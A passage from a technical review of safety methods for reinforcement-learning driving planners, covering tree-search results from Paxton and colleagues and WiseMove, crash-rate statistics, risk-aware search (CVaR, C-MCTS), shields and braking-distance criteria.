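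Learning the high-level policy did not help the simple options, which failed 34 times without it and 36 times with it. One likely reason is that these options change lanes only at constant speed, so a car that has to slow down while merging has no suitable option, however well the program chooses. The search over simple options even did worse than the hand-written policy, which looks ahead only to the next event on the road.

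Paxton and colleagues report that the car with learned options and a hand-set policy usually crashed when other vehicles boxed it in and it needed to slow down. It had suitable options, but without a learned policy as a guide, the search did not find the right sequence.

The results also give indirect evidence that the rule checks help. The versions with a search broke a rule in 2 of 800 drives in total, while the single networks did so in 16 of 400. The simple options contain nothing designed for the traffic rules, so the checks inside the search probably prevented some violations. But the single networks also lacked options, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks.

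Paxton and colleagues didn't test the learned options and the learned high-level policy without the search, or the search without the logic checks. The full design failed 3 times and the 256-unit network 33 times, but the difference could come from the options, the high-level policy, the search or any combination of them. Paxton and colleagues also don't describe how they trained the 256-unit network, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

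Testing the logic checks properly would take several extra versions of the system, because the checks affect both the rewards in training and the penalties in the search. One version would train without the checks but search with them, and another would do the reverse.

### The three trapped cars

All three failures of the full design happened when a stopped car was ahead and another car was driving alongside the ego vehicle at the same speed. In a workshop summary of the work, Paxton and colleagues add that the stopped car was only a short distance away and that the search had no good option to explore.

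The ego vehicle could not change lane without hitting the car beside it, so it could only brake as hard as possible. If the stopped car were 22 metres ahead, or two seconds away at 25 mph, stopping in time would take a deceleration of 2.8 m/s². An ordinary car can easily brake that hard, but the design limits the learned policies to 2 m/s². Some of the three crashes might therefore have been avoidable with harder braking.

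Paxton and colleagues say their system avoids such traps unless it starts in one. If the planner predicts a trap within its ten-second horizon, they expect about two seconds of warning, enough for an emergency stop. But none of the eight options is an emergency stop, and they report no test of one. They also do not say how many of the 100 worlds began with the car already trapped, so readers cannot tell how often it escaped from such a start.

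### WiseMove with and without the search

Lee and colleagues explain that the Waterloo group wanted to measure how safe and scalable the 2017 approach was before considering it for its own vehicle. They tested learned options and a learned high-level policy with and without the search, which provides one of the missing comparisons. Their scenario has no stopped car blocking the lane.

Lee and colleagues ran ten trials of 100 drives for each version. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation across the ten trials in brackets:

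| Version | Success | Rule violation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 89.7% (2.66) | 4.24% (1.88) | 4.41% (1.81) |
| With search | 98.0% (1.05) | 0.60% (0.51) | 1.40% (0.96) |

The outcomes without the search add up to 98.35%, and the remaining drives probably timed out. With the search, they add up to 100%.

The success rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with the search, but the comparison is uneven. The group trained a new high-level policy for each of the ten trials without the search, while it used a single policy in every trial with the search. That policy had already reached 92% success on its own, so the search added six points.

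The true gain may be between six and eight points. If all ten retrained policies had been equally good, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 between batches of 100 drives. The actual figure was 2.66, so there is no sign that some policies were better than others. The policy that scored 92% may have had a lucky test. The conference version of the paper reports an improvement of about 7%.

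Even by the stricter comparison, failures fell from 8% to 2%. Violations fell to about a seventh of their former rate and collisions to about a third. Only 6 violations and 14 collisions remained in 1,000 drives, so the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

The car still collided in about one of every 70 crossings, in a simulator where the search could predict every other car's movements exactly. Lee and colleagues do not break down these collisions by cause, so it is unclear how many a longer search would have prevented.

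Lee and colleagues got the 98% result by searching with a single high-level policy and one set of manoeuvre networks, which they had trained with the extra logic rules. The small standard deviation shows that the result is stable across random traffic, but it doesn't show that training again would produce equally good networks.

### How much can 100 drives show?

Paxton and colleagues' perfect score over 100 drives does not rule out a failure rate of about 3%. A car that fails that often would still complete 100 drives without a failure about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

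The next table gives two-sided 95% confidence intervals for the main results. The upper limit for zero failures is 3.6%, slightly higher than the one-sided limit.

| Result | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 full design, no stopped car | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| 2017 full design, stopped car | 3% | 0.6–8.5% |
| Learned options, high-level policy set by hand, no stopped car | 4% | 1.1–9.9% |
| Learned options, high-level policy set by hand, stopped car | 11% | 5.6–18.8% |
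| Single 256-unit network, no stopped car | 6% | 2.2–12.6% |
| Single 256-unit network, stopped car | 33% | 23.9–43.1% |
| Hand-written policy, stopped car | 19% | 11.8–28.1% |
| WiseMove without search, all failures | 10.3% | 8.5–12.4% |
| WiseMove with search, all failures | 2.0% | 1.2–3.1% |
| WiseMove with search, collisions only | 1.4% | 0.8–2.3% |

With a stopped car ahead, the full design clearly beat both the hand-written policy and the single network. The benefit of learning the high-level policy is less certain. Without a stopped car, there were 4 failures without this learning and 0 with it. If the two versions were equally good, one of them would have all four failures about one time in eight. For the harder variant, with 11 failures and 3, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty.

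If every method drove in the same 100 worlds, as seems likely, comparing the results world by world could settle this more precisely, for example by showing whether the full design failed only where every other method failed too. Paxton and colleagues published only the totals, which don't allow that comparison.

The two groups' results are compatible. If Paxton and colleagues' design had WiseMove's failure rate of 2%, it would have about a 13% chance of completing 100 drives without a failure.

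Showing that a car is safe enough for the road takes far more drives. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that collisions happen in fewer than one crossing in 10,000, the number of collision-free crossings must be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

If one collision happens during the test, the required number of crossings rises to about 47,000, and with two collisions it rises to about 63,000. The car also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of one collision in 20,000 crossings, half the permitted rate, it would complete 30,000 crossings without a collision only 22% of the time. With a rate of one in 100,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

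WiseMove falls far short of this standard. At its measured rate, it would have about 420 collisions in 30,000 crossings. Even passing the test would show that a car was safe only at this crossing and among these simulated drivers.

### What the search cost

According to the guide by Lee and colleagues, the full evaluation of 1,000 drives takes about 16 hours with the search and about 5 minutes without it. That is 58 seconds per drive with the search and 0.3 seconds without, so the search makes testing about 190 times slower. The group used a desktop computer with a four-core Intel i7-7700 processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

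The program chooses an option about 20 times in a full-length drive. If it runs a new search before each choice, it takes about three seconds to plan the next second of driving, which is too slow to control a car in real time.

The time the search takes also limits how much anyone can test. On one such computer, 30,000 drives would take about 20 days with the search and two and a half hours without it. The drives are independent, so 100 computers could finish in about five hours, but every change to the networks or the search would require a new test.

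If it ran a one-second search every second, even Paxton and colleagues' faster program would have no time to spare. At 25 mph the car travels 11 metres during each search, so the program would have to plan from the car's predicted position one second ahead. The group expected a version for a real vehicle to be much better optimised and to run while the car was driving. Training the options took about 12 hours on a computer with a laptop graphics chip.

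Both running times are now out of date. *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a manoeuvre planner whose tree search took a median of 114 milliseconds when it cut off unpromising branches and 196 milliseconds when it did not. Without this pruning, the search sometimes got stuck in the tree and took far longer. A median of 114 milliseconds leaves most of each second free, though the comparison with 2017 is only rough because the tasks and computers differ.

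Computing speed was also a reason such planners stayed in simulators for so long. Tomov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, researchers had previously tested MCTS for self-driving cars only in simulation. They attributed this to the number of simulations MCTS needs, which grows exponentially with the size of the search space, and designed their own planner to fit the computing power of a real car.

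### Has anyone repeated the results?

WiseMove is the closest thing to an independent replication of the 2017 experiment. Lee and colleagues write that they reproduced published results, but in the conference version they claim to have reproduced only "some of the quantitative results". They obtained these only after adding logic rules that the 2017 paper does not mention.

The two experiments are also hard to compare directly because their setups differ. WiseMove has five options instead of eight, and its search runs half as many simulations and looks about half as far ahead. Its scenario has no stopped car, so it does not test the most impressive result from 2017, the drop to 3 failures on a blocked road.

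The full paper on the 2017 system gives a penalty of −200 for breaking a constraint, while Paxton and colleagues' workshop summary of the system gives −100 for a collision or violation. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess which value produced the results.

WiseMove is easier to check because its repository includes trained networks as well as code. Rerunning the tests with those networks can confirm the success rates, but it does not show how reliably training produces such networks. In one version of the guide, Lee and colleagues warn that results vary widely between training runs, especially for Stop and KeepLane, and suggest doubling the default 100,000 training steps. In another version, they warn that a high-level policy with only half the usual training will not reproduce the published results, even with the tree search.

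No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. The follow-up work came from Waterloo itself. In their 2019 slides, Lee and colleagues listed two future tasks, comparing learned planners with hand-coded ones and moving from simulation to a real car. Balakrishnan's *Closing the Modelling Gap* later made that comparison for a policy trained in WiseMove and transferred to a more realistic simulator.

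## Why does the look-ahead not guarantee safety?

The WiseMove group writes that checking the rules during learning and planning typically improves safety but does not guarantee it, because training is finite and neural networks only approximate what they are meant to learn. The tree search can also miss a danger, stop too soon, run out of safe options, or choose an option that is better on average but occasionally ends in a crash. Later researchers changed the search to address some of these weaknesses and proved guarantees for their versions, but under assumptions that would be hard for a driving program to meet.

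### Dangers that the simulations miss

Suppose that a car on the cross road runs its stop sign in 1% of simulated futures. WiseMove simulates 50 futures by default. If these are independent, the probability that none of them includes the violation is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If the search divides the 50 equally among three options, each gets about 17, and the probability that a given option's simulations all miss the violation is 84%. For a 95% chance that at least one includes it, the search needs about 300 simulations per option.

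Estimating the probability of a danger takes far more simulations. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative uncertainty of such an estimate as roughly 1/√(*mp*), where *m* is the number of simulations and *p* is the probability of the event. If the probability is 1%, it takes about 10,000 simulations to reduce the uncertainty to a tenth of the true value.

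Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating rare events more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. If the program makes the other car run the stop sign in 20% of simulations, it counts each one as a twentieth of a case, so the estimate stays correct on average. The probability of missing the danger in 50 simulations then falls to about 1 in 70,000. *LEADER* (2022) applies this to driving, using a learned component to direct the search towards the riskier behaviours of other road users.

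Running more simulations helps only if the simulated drivers vary. In both central designs they appear to follow one fixed program, which always stops at the stop sign, so more simulations would never include a driver who runs it. Importance sampling would not help either, because an event that has zero probability in the model gets a weight of zero.

Tree search can also overlook a short path to disaster because it concentrates on promising branches. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied this in chess with UCT, Kocsis and Szepesvári's form of tree search. They looked at "traps", moves after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), a trap that loses in five moves should score −1. In one position, UCT gave such a trap −0.066, almost the same as the −0.056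 it gave its preferred move.

More computing did not solve the problem. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside such a trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needs to find the forced loss. The score still stayed above −0.15, because UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the loss. Traffic has fewer such traps than chess because other drivers are not trying to cause a crash. But a dangerous option can still look almost as good as a safe one if most of its simulated continuations end well.

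### Dangers beyond the end of the tree

A crash can become unavoidable several seconds before it happens. Suppose a car is driving at 25 mph, 40 metres behind a stopped vehicle, with no room to change lane. If it brakes immediately at 2 m/s², the design's limit, it stops almost 9 metres short of the vehicle. If it keeps its speed for one second before braking, it has only 29 metres left, and even braking at the limit ends in a collision at about 3 m/s.

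That collision comes 5.04 seconds after the choice, but WiseMove's default tree covers at most five seconds. The search would end just before the impact, so both choices would look free of collisions. Continuing might even score higher, because the running cost penalises driving below the target speed.

Paxton and colleagues search ten seconds ahead, which is enough in this example, but braking from 50 mph to a standstill at 2 m/s² takes 11 seconds. Deeper trees are also harder to search, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With three options every second, a ten-second tree has 243 times as many as a five-second one. A learned estimate of how good the last state is, like the one Hoel and colleagues use, can account for what happens after the search ends, but it can be wrong.

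Even when the search detects the danger in time, there may be no safe option to choose, as with the trapped cars in the 2017 tests. The search ranks the available options, and Paxton and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the best one is good enough.

The scores also barely reflect how harmful a crash would be. In WiseMove's formula, the penalty for a collision does not depend on the speed of impact, but discounting shrinks it with time. With a penalty of 200 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash after two seconds counts as −164 and one after four seconds as −134. A search with these settings would rank a later crash above an earlier, gentler one, although hard braking often makes a crash both later and gentler. A guaranteed fallback has to come from outside the search, for example from a component that always keeps a safe stop available.

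### How a good average can hide a crash

Lee and colleagues call MCTS an "expected-outcome algorithm" and use it to choose the safest next option, but the option with the best expected outcome is not always the safest. Suppose option A earns +200 in 98% of simulated futures and crashes in the other 2%, earning −200, while option B always earns +180. A's average is 0.98 × 200 − 0.02 × 200 = 192, so the search picks A.

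A planner can instead compare the worst outcomes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. The worst 5% of A's futures consist of the 2% with a crash and another 3% that earn +200, so A's CVaR is

(2 × (−200) + 3 × 200) / 5 = 40

B's CVaR is 180, so a planner that compares the worst 5% of outcomes picks B. Its pick depends on the share it compares. For the worst 2%, A scores −200. For the worst 40%, A and B score the same, and for any larger share A scores higher again.

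A larger crash penalty would also change the decision, but in this example it would have to exceed 800. With CVaR, the designer can keep the rewards as they are and set the degree of caution separately.

CVaR can still miss dangers. There is a 36% chance that 50 simulations of option A include no crash, and A then appears to earn 200 every time and beats B on any measure. Even when crashes occur, the worst 5% of 50 simulations is only two or three results, so the estimate is very noisy. In a fully deterministic simulator, a fixed sequence of options has only one outcome, so its CVaR equals its average.

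### Pruning branches with a safety critic

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) gives each step a reward and a separate cost for danger. The planner must maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit.

The method requires two simulators, a fast one for planning and a slower, more accurate one for training. Before deployment, the accurate simulator produces data for a *safety critic*, a group of neural networks that predict the future cost of each action. The program varies the penalty for cost while it collects these data, so it gathers many examples close to the limit between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

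Before the search adds an action to the tree after *t* steps, it calculates the cost so far plus γᵗ times the critic's prediction of further cost, and discards the branch if the total exceeds the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 1, γ is 0.95, the cost over the first three steps is 0.4 and the critic predicts a further 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.857 × 0.8 = 1.09, so the search discards the branch and uses its simulations on other branches.

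If the critic's networks disagree too much about an action, the program ignores their prediction and keeps the branch. Networks tend to disagree about situations unlike their training data, so the protection can disappear in those situations. In the tests, with a strict disagreement threshold of 0.1, the program ignored most predictions and the average cost exceeded the limit, while with a threshold of 0.5 the cost stayed within it.

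Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS on small grid problems, not on driving. In one, a rover collects rocks and must limit how often it uses a sensor to check their quality, so "unsafe" only means exceeding that limit. On a medium-sized grid, C-MCTS earned a reward of 11.0 with 1,024 simulations, while an earlier constrained search earned 9.83 with about a million. C-MCTS also exceeded the sensor limit less often.

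They also argue that training will eventually produce a policy that respects the limit. If the critic underestimates an action's cost, the planner will try the action in the accurate simulator, exceed the limit, and thereby produce the data that corrects the critic. This argument, which they give only as a sketch, has several conditions:

- The search must have unlimited simulations, because it relies on MCTS converging to the best policy.
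- Training must visit every situation in which the critic underestimates the cost.
- Correcting one prediction must not spoil others, which retraining a neural network does not ensure.

The result also concerns expected cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one drive out of a hundred meets that limit. Only a limit of zero rules out rare crashes, since costs cannot be negative.

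*Threshold UCT* (2024) does not need a critic trained in advance. As it searches, it estimates how much reward is available at each level of cost, and uses these estimates to choose actions that are both safe and rewarding. In its tests, it needed far fewer simulations than competing methods.

### Putting a limit on the worst outcomes

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the CVaR of the cost instead of its average. In their driving experiments, they measure the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes. For a single type of cost, their first algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, scores each option like this:

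score = Q + b₁ − λ · (CVaR + b₂ − B)

Here Q is the option's average reward, CVaR is its estimated cost in the worst cases, and B is the remaining cost budget. The terms b₁ and b₂ allow for uncertainty and shrink as the search tries the option more often. The weight λ rises whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget, so dangerous options score lower and lower.

The safety theorem requires the cost of each step to lie between 0 and 1 and the estimated CVaR to be within the budget. If the search has visited a node often enough, the true CVaR then exceeds the budget by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one type of cost, the required number of visits is

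N ≥ 4 · ln(2/δ) / ((1 − α)² · ε²)

where 1 − α is the share of worst cases. For the worst 10%, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is about 148,000. The theorem requires this many visits at every node, while WiseMove by default runs 50 simulations for the whole tree.

The proof also has gaps. It sets the number of simulated outcomes equal to the number of time steps in the planning horizon (20 in the driving experiments), although these are different quantities. It also relies on a statistical inequality for independent outcomes, but results in a search tree are not independent.

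Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithms on a highway, a roundabout, an intersection and a racetrack in a two-dimensional driving simulator. A crash has a penalty of 1, and smaller faults such as drifting out of lane have lower penalties. The table gives the averages over 30 runs at the intersection. W-MCTS is a second version of the algorithm, which adds a safety margin.

| Method | Reward | CVaR of cost (worst 10%) | Average cost |
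|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.405 | 0.724 | 0.593 |
| Constrained search (C-MCTS) | 0.520 | 0.593 | 0.471 |
| Risk-averse MCTS | 0.642 | 0.453 | 0.348 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.738 | 0.332 | 0.253 |
| W-MCTS | 0.807 | 0.270 | 0.181 |

The new algorithms did best in every column, and the methods ranked in the same order in the other three scenarios. But reward and average cost add up to almost exactly 1 in every row. Any method that lowered the cost therefore also raised the reward, so the experiment does not show how much progress a car would have to give up to be safer.

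The results also do not clearly show that the algorithms kept to their budget of 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20 steps. If the figures are averages per step, even W-MCTS exceeded 0.2. If they are totals, ordinary MCTS was also far below 4, so the limit made no difference. Zhang and colleagues do not report crashes separately from lesser faults, so it is unclear how many collisions the new methods prevented.

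*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stores the distribution of results for each option instead of just the average. One version, CATSO, sorts results into bins, while the other, PATSO, keeps individual results and merges the closest ones when memory runs short. Both choose options by their CVaR plus a bonus for those the search has rarely tried.

Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected error in the value at the root shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so four times as many simulations halve the bound. Unlike the proof for CVaR-MCTS, their proof allows for results that change as the search below them improves. It assumes a tree of limited depth, bounded rewards, a finite number of outcomes for each action and a single best action at every node. The proof covers CATSO with fixed bins and PATSO with unlimited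 memory, but the experiments used adjustable bins and limited memory.

The theorem also uses a different kind of CVaR from the worked example. It selects the worst cases again at each step of the tree, instead of once over complete drives. With a share of 5%, two steps can narrow the calculation to the worst 1 in 400 cases, so the planner may be much more cautious than someone choosing 5% would expect.

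One of their five tests is a route-planning task on a small road map, where fast roads usually carry a small penalty but occasionally a very large one. After each search, the group tested the method's recommendation on 200 simulated trips, and they repeated the whole test 50 times. Ordinary UCT averaged 2.78 severe events per 200 trips, CATSO 3.36 and PATSO none. Storing the spread of results was therefore not enough by itself, although both CATSO and PATSO greatly reduced severe events in the other four tests. These searches used between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, at least 100 times as many as Paxton and colleagues ran.

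### When the simulator is wrong

The CVaR theorems above concern simulated outcomes. If drivers run stop signs less often in the simulator than on real roads, even a perfect calculation of the worst 5% of simulated outcomes will underestimate the danger. Trinh and colleagues leave the problem of model errors to future work.

W-MCTS is meant to allow for such errors. It adds a margin to the estimated CVaR, as if the true distribution of costs could differ from the simulated one by a certain distance. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the margin is 10 · ε₀/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state and ε₀ is a constant that the designer sets. According to the theorem, the true CVaR stays within the budget with probability at least

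1 − 2/T² − 2 · exp(−2ε₀²)

where T is the number of simulations, provided that the estimate plus the margin is within the budget. With ε₀ = 0.1 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. For 95% confidence, ε₀ must be about 1.36. The margin after 50 visits is then 1.9, although the costs in the proof cannot exceed 1, so no option could pass the test. The margin falls to 0.1 only after about 18,400 visits.

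A more basic problem is that the margin shrinks with every simulated visit, even though repeating a simulation provides no information about real drivers. A million visits give a very precise estimate of what the simulator predicts, but those predictions may be as wrong as before. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting ε₀ by comparing simulated with real trajectories. This would make the margin more realistic at first, but it would still shrink towards zero.

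C-MCTS addresses part of the problem by learning about danger from the more accurate of its two simulators. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the vehicle into unsafe squares. The planning simulator did not model the wind, while the training simulator used a 25% probability of a push, below the true 30%. C-MCTS avoided the windy route and never entered an unsafe square. The earlier constrained search, which relied on the planning simulator alone, sometimes did.

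The critic still inherits the errors of the simulator that trained it. In the rover task, the group made the training simulator overstate the accuracy of the rover's sensor. The rover performed more safely with errors of up to 11.7% than with errors of up to 32.5%. With the larger errors, the critic had learned to rely too heavily on the sensor, and the rover broke its cost limit. The group acknowledges that gaps between simulation and reality may remain.

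Another approach is to plan for a set of possible models and choose the option with the highest average in the worst case. In the earlier example, option A's crash probability is 2% in the simulator. If the true figure could be as high as 5%, A's worst-case average is 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 200 = 180, the same as B's. If it could be above 5%, the planner chooses B, even though it still compares only averages.

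*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) introduces a sampling planner of this kind, Robust Sparse Sampling, with a proven bound on its error for a finite number of samples. Its computing effort does not depend on the number of possible states, which matters for driving because positions and speeds are continuous. In two test problems with a wrong model, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than the ordinary version. But the guarantee holds only if the real world lies within the set of models the planner considers. It does not apply if the designer allows for crash probabilities of up to 5% and the true figure is 10%, or if the danger comes from a pedestrian and the simulator contains only cars.

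## Can unsafe manoeuvres be blocked before they start?

Tree search picks the best option it has simulated, even if that option is dangerous. A shield removes dangerous choices before the car commits to one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning. Before driving starts, a program computes a safe set, the states from which the car can still obey a given rule whatever its surroundings do. The shield then blocks every action that could take the car out of this set, both during and after training.

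### Computing the safe set

The program treats driving as a game between the car and its surroundings, which the car wins if it never breaks a safety rule written in temporal logic. The program takes this rule and an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the surroundings could do. It starts with every state in which the rule still holds, then removes each state from which the surroundings could force the car out of the remaining set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

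In the earlier example, the car is driving at 25 mph, 40 metres behind a stopped vehicle, with no room to change lane. If it held its speed for one more second, the gap would be shorter than its stopping distance, and the safe set excludes all such states. The shield therefore blocks that choice immediately, while a five-second search tree would miss the crash.

Alshiekh and colleagues also work through an example with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again. This limit follows from the rules and the abstraction together, without anyone having written it into the rules.

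A shield can come before the learned policy and give it a list of safe actions, much as WiseMove's preconditions give the high-level policy a list of options. It can also come after the policy and replace unsafe actions with safe ones, which works even for a network that is already trained. A shield placed after the policy has to stay on permanently, because the network may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield corrects.

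Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the car never breaks the rule as long as the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation. In a small driving test with no other traffic, a car circled a block in a simulated square of 480 by 480 pixels. The car never hit a wall with the shield, which took two seconds to compute, but was still crashing at the end of training without it.

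They say the main downside is the need for a model, which they argue is unavoidable because a program cannot identify unsafe actions without some description of their consequences. The guarantee no longer holds if the surroundings do something that the abstraction excludes. This is a minor worry for a wall, but other drivers are much harder to describe.

### Accepting a small risk

A shield that allows no risk may never let the car enter an intersection if its model includes the possibility that any driver could run a stop sign at any moment. Excluding that possibility would make the model wrong about some drivers.

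In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues accept a small risk. Their car must turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, while another car and a pedestrian may cross its path. The probability that it reaches its goal without a collision, written `(not collision) U goal`, should be above 0.9999.

For every state s and action a, a model checker computes P(s, a), the highest probability of satisfying the rule that any policy could achieve after that action. It sets P to 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, then repeats this update until the numbers settle:

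P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each state. The update has the form of the Bellman equation, with the probability of success in place of reward. A DQN then chooses from four accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s², excluding any whose P(s, a) is not above 0.9999. If none qualifies, the car takes the one with the highest P.

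The model checker needs a finite list of states, so Bouton and colleagues divide the road into 2-metre cells and vehicle speeds into 2 m/s steps. This gives 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To reduce the computation, they solve the problem separately for the other car and the pedestrian, and allow only actions that pass both checks. If no action passes both, the ego vehicle brakes hard.

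They tested each method in 10,000 simulated drives. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps to reach the goal:

| Method | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
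| Reinforcement learning with the shield | 0.00%, 17.2 steps | 0.00%, 22.4 steps | 0.00%, 28.5 steps |

The shield made the turn about 50% slower with another car present and almost 30% slower with both a car and a pedestrian. With only a pedestrian, the shielded car was faster, possibly because its training included no collisions and could focus on speed. Without the shield, a collision penalty of five times the reward for arriving made the car stay where it was.

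Even 10,000 drives without a collision cannot confirm that the collision rate is within the permitted 1 in 10,000, because the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

The guarantee also holds only if the simulated traffic is at least as dangerous as real traffic and the ego vehicle knows the other road users' routes, including whether the other car is about to turn. Rounding positions and speeds to a grid introduces further errors, which the designer has to offset with a stricter threshold. A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019), applied the method to more complex scenes but still needed a grid and a complete model of how the traffic moves.

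### How permitted risks add up

The check used by Bouton and colleagues does not guarantee that the trained policy satisfies the rule with the chosen probability, although they write that it does. P(s, a) assumes that the car behaves as safely as possible after the action, but the car may take another slightly risky action at each later step.

Suppose the car can edge forward with a collision risk of 0.00009, and the safest policy from then on carries no risk. The shield allows this because the probability of success is 0.99991. If the car does this 20 times in a row, the total risk is about 0.0018, or 18 times the limit of 0.0001.

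*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) identifies this as a general flaw of standard probabilistic shields. Removing the flaw makes a shield more restrictive. Some actions are safe only if the right action follows, and a shield that cannot rely on that follow-up has to block them, even for policies that would have continued safely.

A related problem with shields that look a fixed number of steps ahead is that the policy may reach a state where no action meets the safety threshold, according to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state over the whole run, and proves both safety and optimality. Those proofs apply only to models with a finite number of states, so a model of driving would again need a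 grid and a limit on the number of road users.

### A braking check for every option

De Cooman and Suykens avoid a model of other drivers' behaviour and use a formula for stopping distances. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane highway and must satisfy this braking criterion:

min(Δx, Δx + v_L²/(2b) − v_F²/(2b)) > Δx_safe

Here Δx is the gap between two vehicles, v_L is the speed of the leading vehicle, v_F is the speed of the following vehicle, b is the maximum braking deceleration of both, and Δx_safe is the smallest acceptable gap. Since v²/(2b) is a stopping distance, the longer expression is the gap that would remain if both vehicles braked to a stop at b. The current gap matters on its own when the leading vehicle is faster, because that vehicle may still be too close even as it pulls away.

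Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 25 m/s. Let b be 5 m/s² and the smallest acceptable gap 5 metres. The car ahead needs 62.5 metres to stop and the ego vehicle needs 90, so 40 + 62.5 − 90 = 12.5 metres would remain, and the criterion holds. At 32 m/s only 0.1 metres would remain, so the ego vehicle may keep its current speed but may not accelerate to that speed.

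The gap is closing by 5 metres per second, so the remaining distance falls to 5 metres after 1.5 seconds. From then on, the ego vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed either. It can still slow to 28 m/s, which would leave 16.6 metres.

The criterion decides when each option may start and when it must stop:

| Option | What the car does | When it may start | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Brakes as hard as the limits allow and holds its position across the road | Always | After one step |
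| Maintain | Keeps its speed and position | The criterion holds for both | After one step |
| Slower or faster | Changes speed in steps of 2 m/s | The criterion holds at the target speed | It reaches that speed, or the criterion fails |
| Lane change left or right | Moves to the centre of the next lane | The criterion holds in the target position and the speed is at least 3 m/s | It reaches the centre, the criterion fails or the speed drops below 3 m/s |

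WiseMove's preconditions mostly concern the traffic rules and the car's place on the road. These conditions test whether the car could still stop. They also apply while the option runs, because the program limits every speed and steering target to the range the criterion allows. The emergency option ensures that the list of available options is never empty. If the car is already in an unsafe state, this option moves it towards the nearest safe state.

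To check an option in advance, the program instantly places the ego vehicle at its target position and speed and leaves every other vehicle where it is. It then tests the criterion there and at points in between. This prediction is crude for a lane change that takes five seconds, because a car that is 5 m/s faster gains 25 metres in that time. To compensate, the program repeats the check at every step and ends the lane change if the check fails. The car can then return to the centre of its old lane, if that passes the check, or use the emergency option.

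None of the 40 policies that De Cooman and Suykens trained crashed, in training or in evaluation. Each was trained for up to 1.5 million steps, so this result covers far more driving than the tests of the two central designs. Ten of the policies had no options but worked under the same braking limits, so the limits, rather than the options, explain the absence of crashes.

Cars with lane-change options stayed better centred in their lanes and did not overshoot when changing lanes. Training with options took 10% to 30% longer, depending on how the policy combined them. All four kinds of learned policy did better than a conservative hand-written driver in every traffic density. However, they all had the braking limits, so the experiment cannot show how much the limits reduced speed.

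The criterion assumes that the vehicle ahead cannot stop more abruptly than the ego vehicle. In the example above, if the leading car could brake at 7 m/s², it would stop in only 44.6 metres, and the ego vehicle would hit it despite having passed the check. The same would happen if the leading car ran into an obstacle and stopped almost instantly. The simulated drivers follow fixed programs, so the simulations may never have tested this assumption. The formula also applies only to one vehicle following another and has no term for a car crossing from the side.

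Options do not always make a car's behaviour easy to read. The policies learned to slightly favour the emergency option for simply holding position in the lane, because it had the same effect as Maintain. An observer who saw "Emergency" on the display would have been alarmed for no reason. De Cooman and Suykens suggest a small penalty for using the emergency option.

### Learning the safety of a whole option

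A braking formula covers only one kind of danger. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, instead train a critic to estimate the probability that an option will finish without breaking any rule. They start from an existing one-step shield, in which a small logic program gives the probability P(safe | s, a) that the next action is safe. For an option o, the probability obeys a recursive formula:

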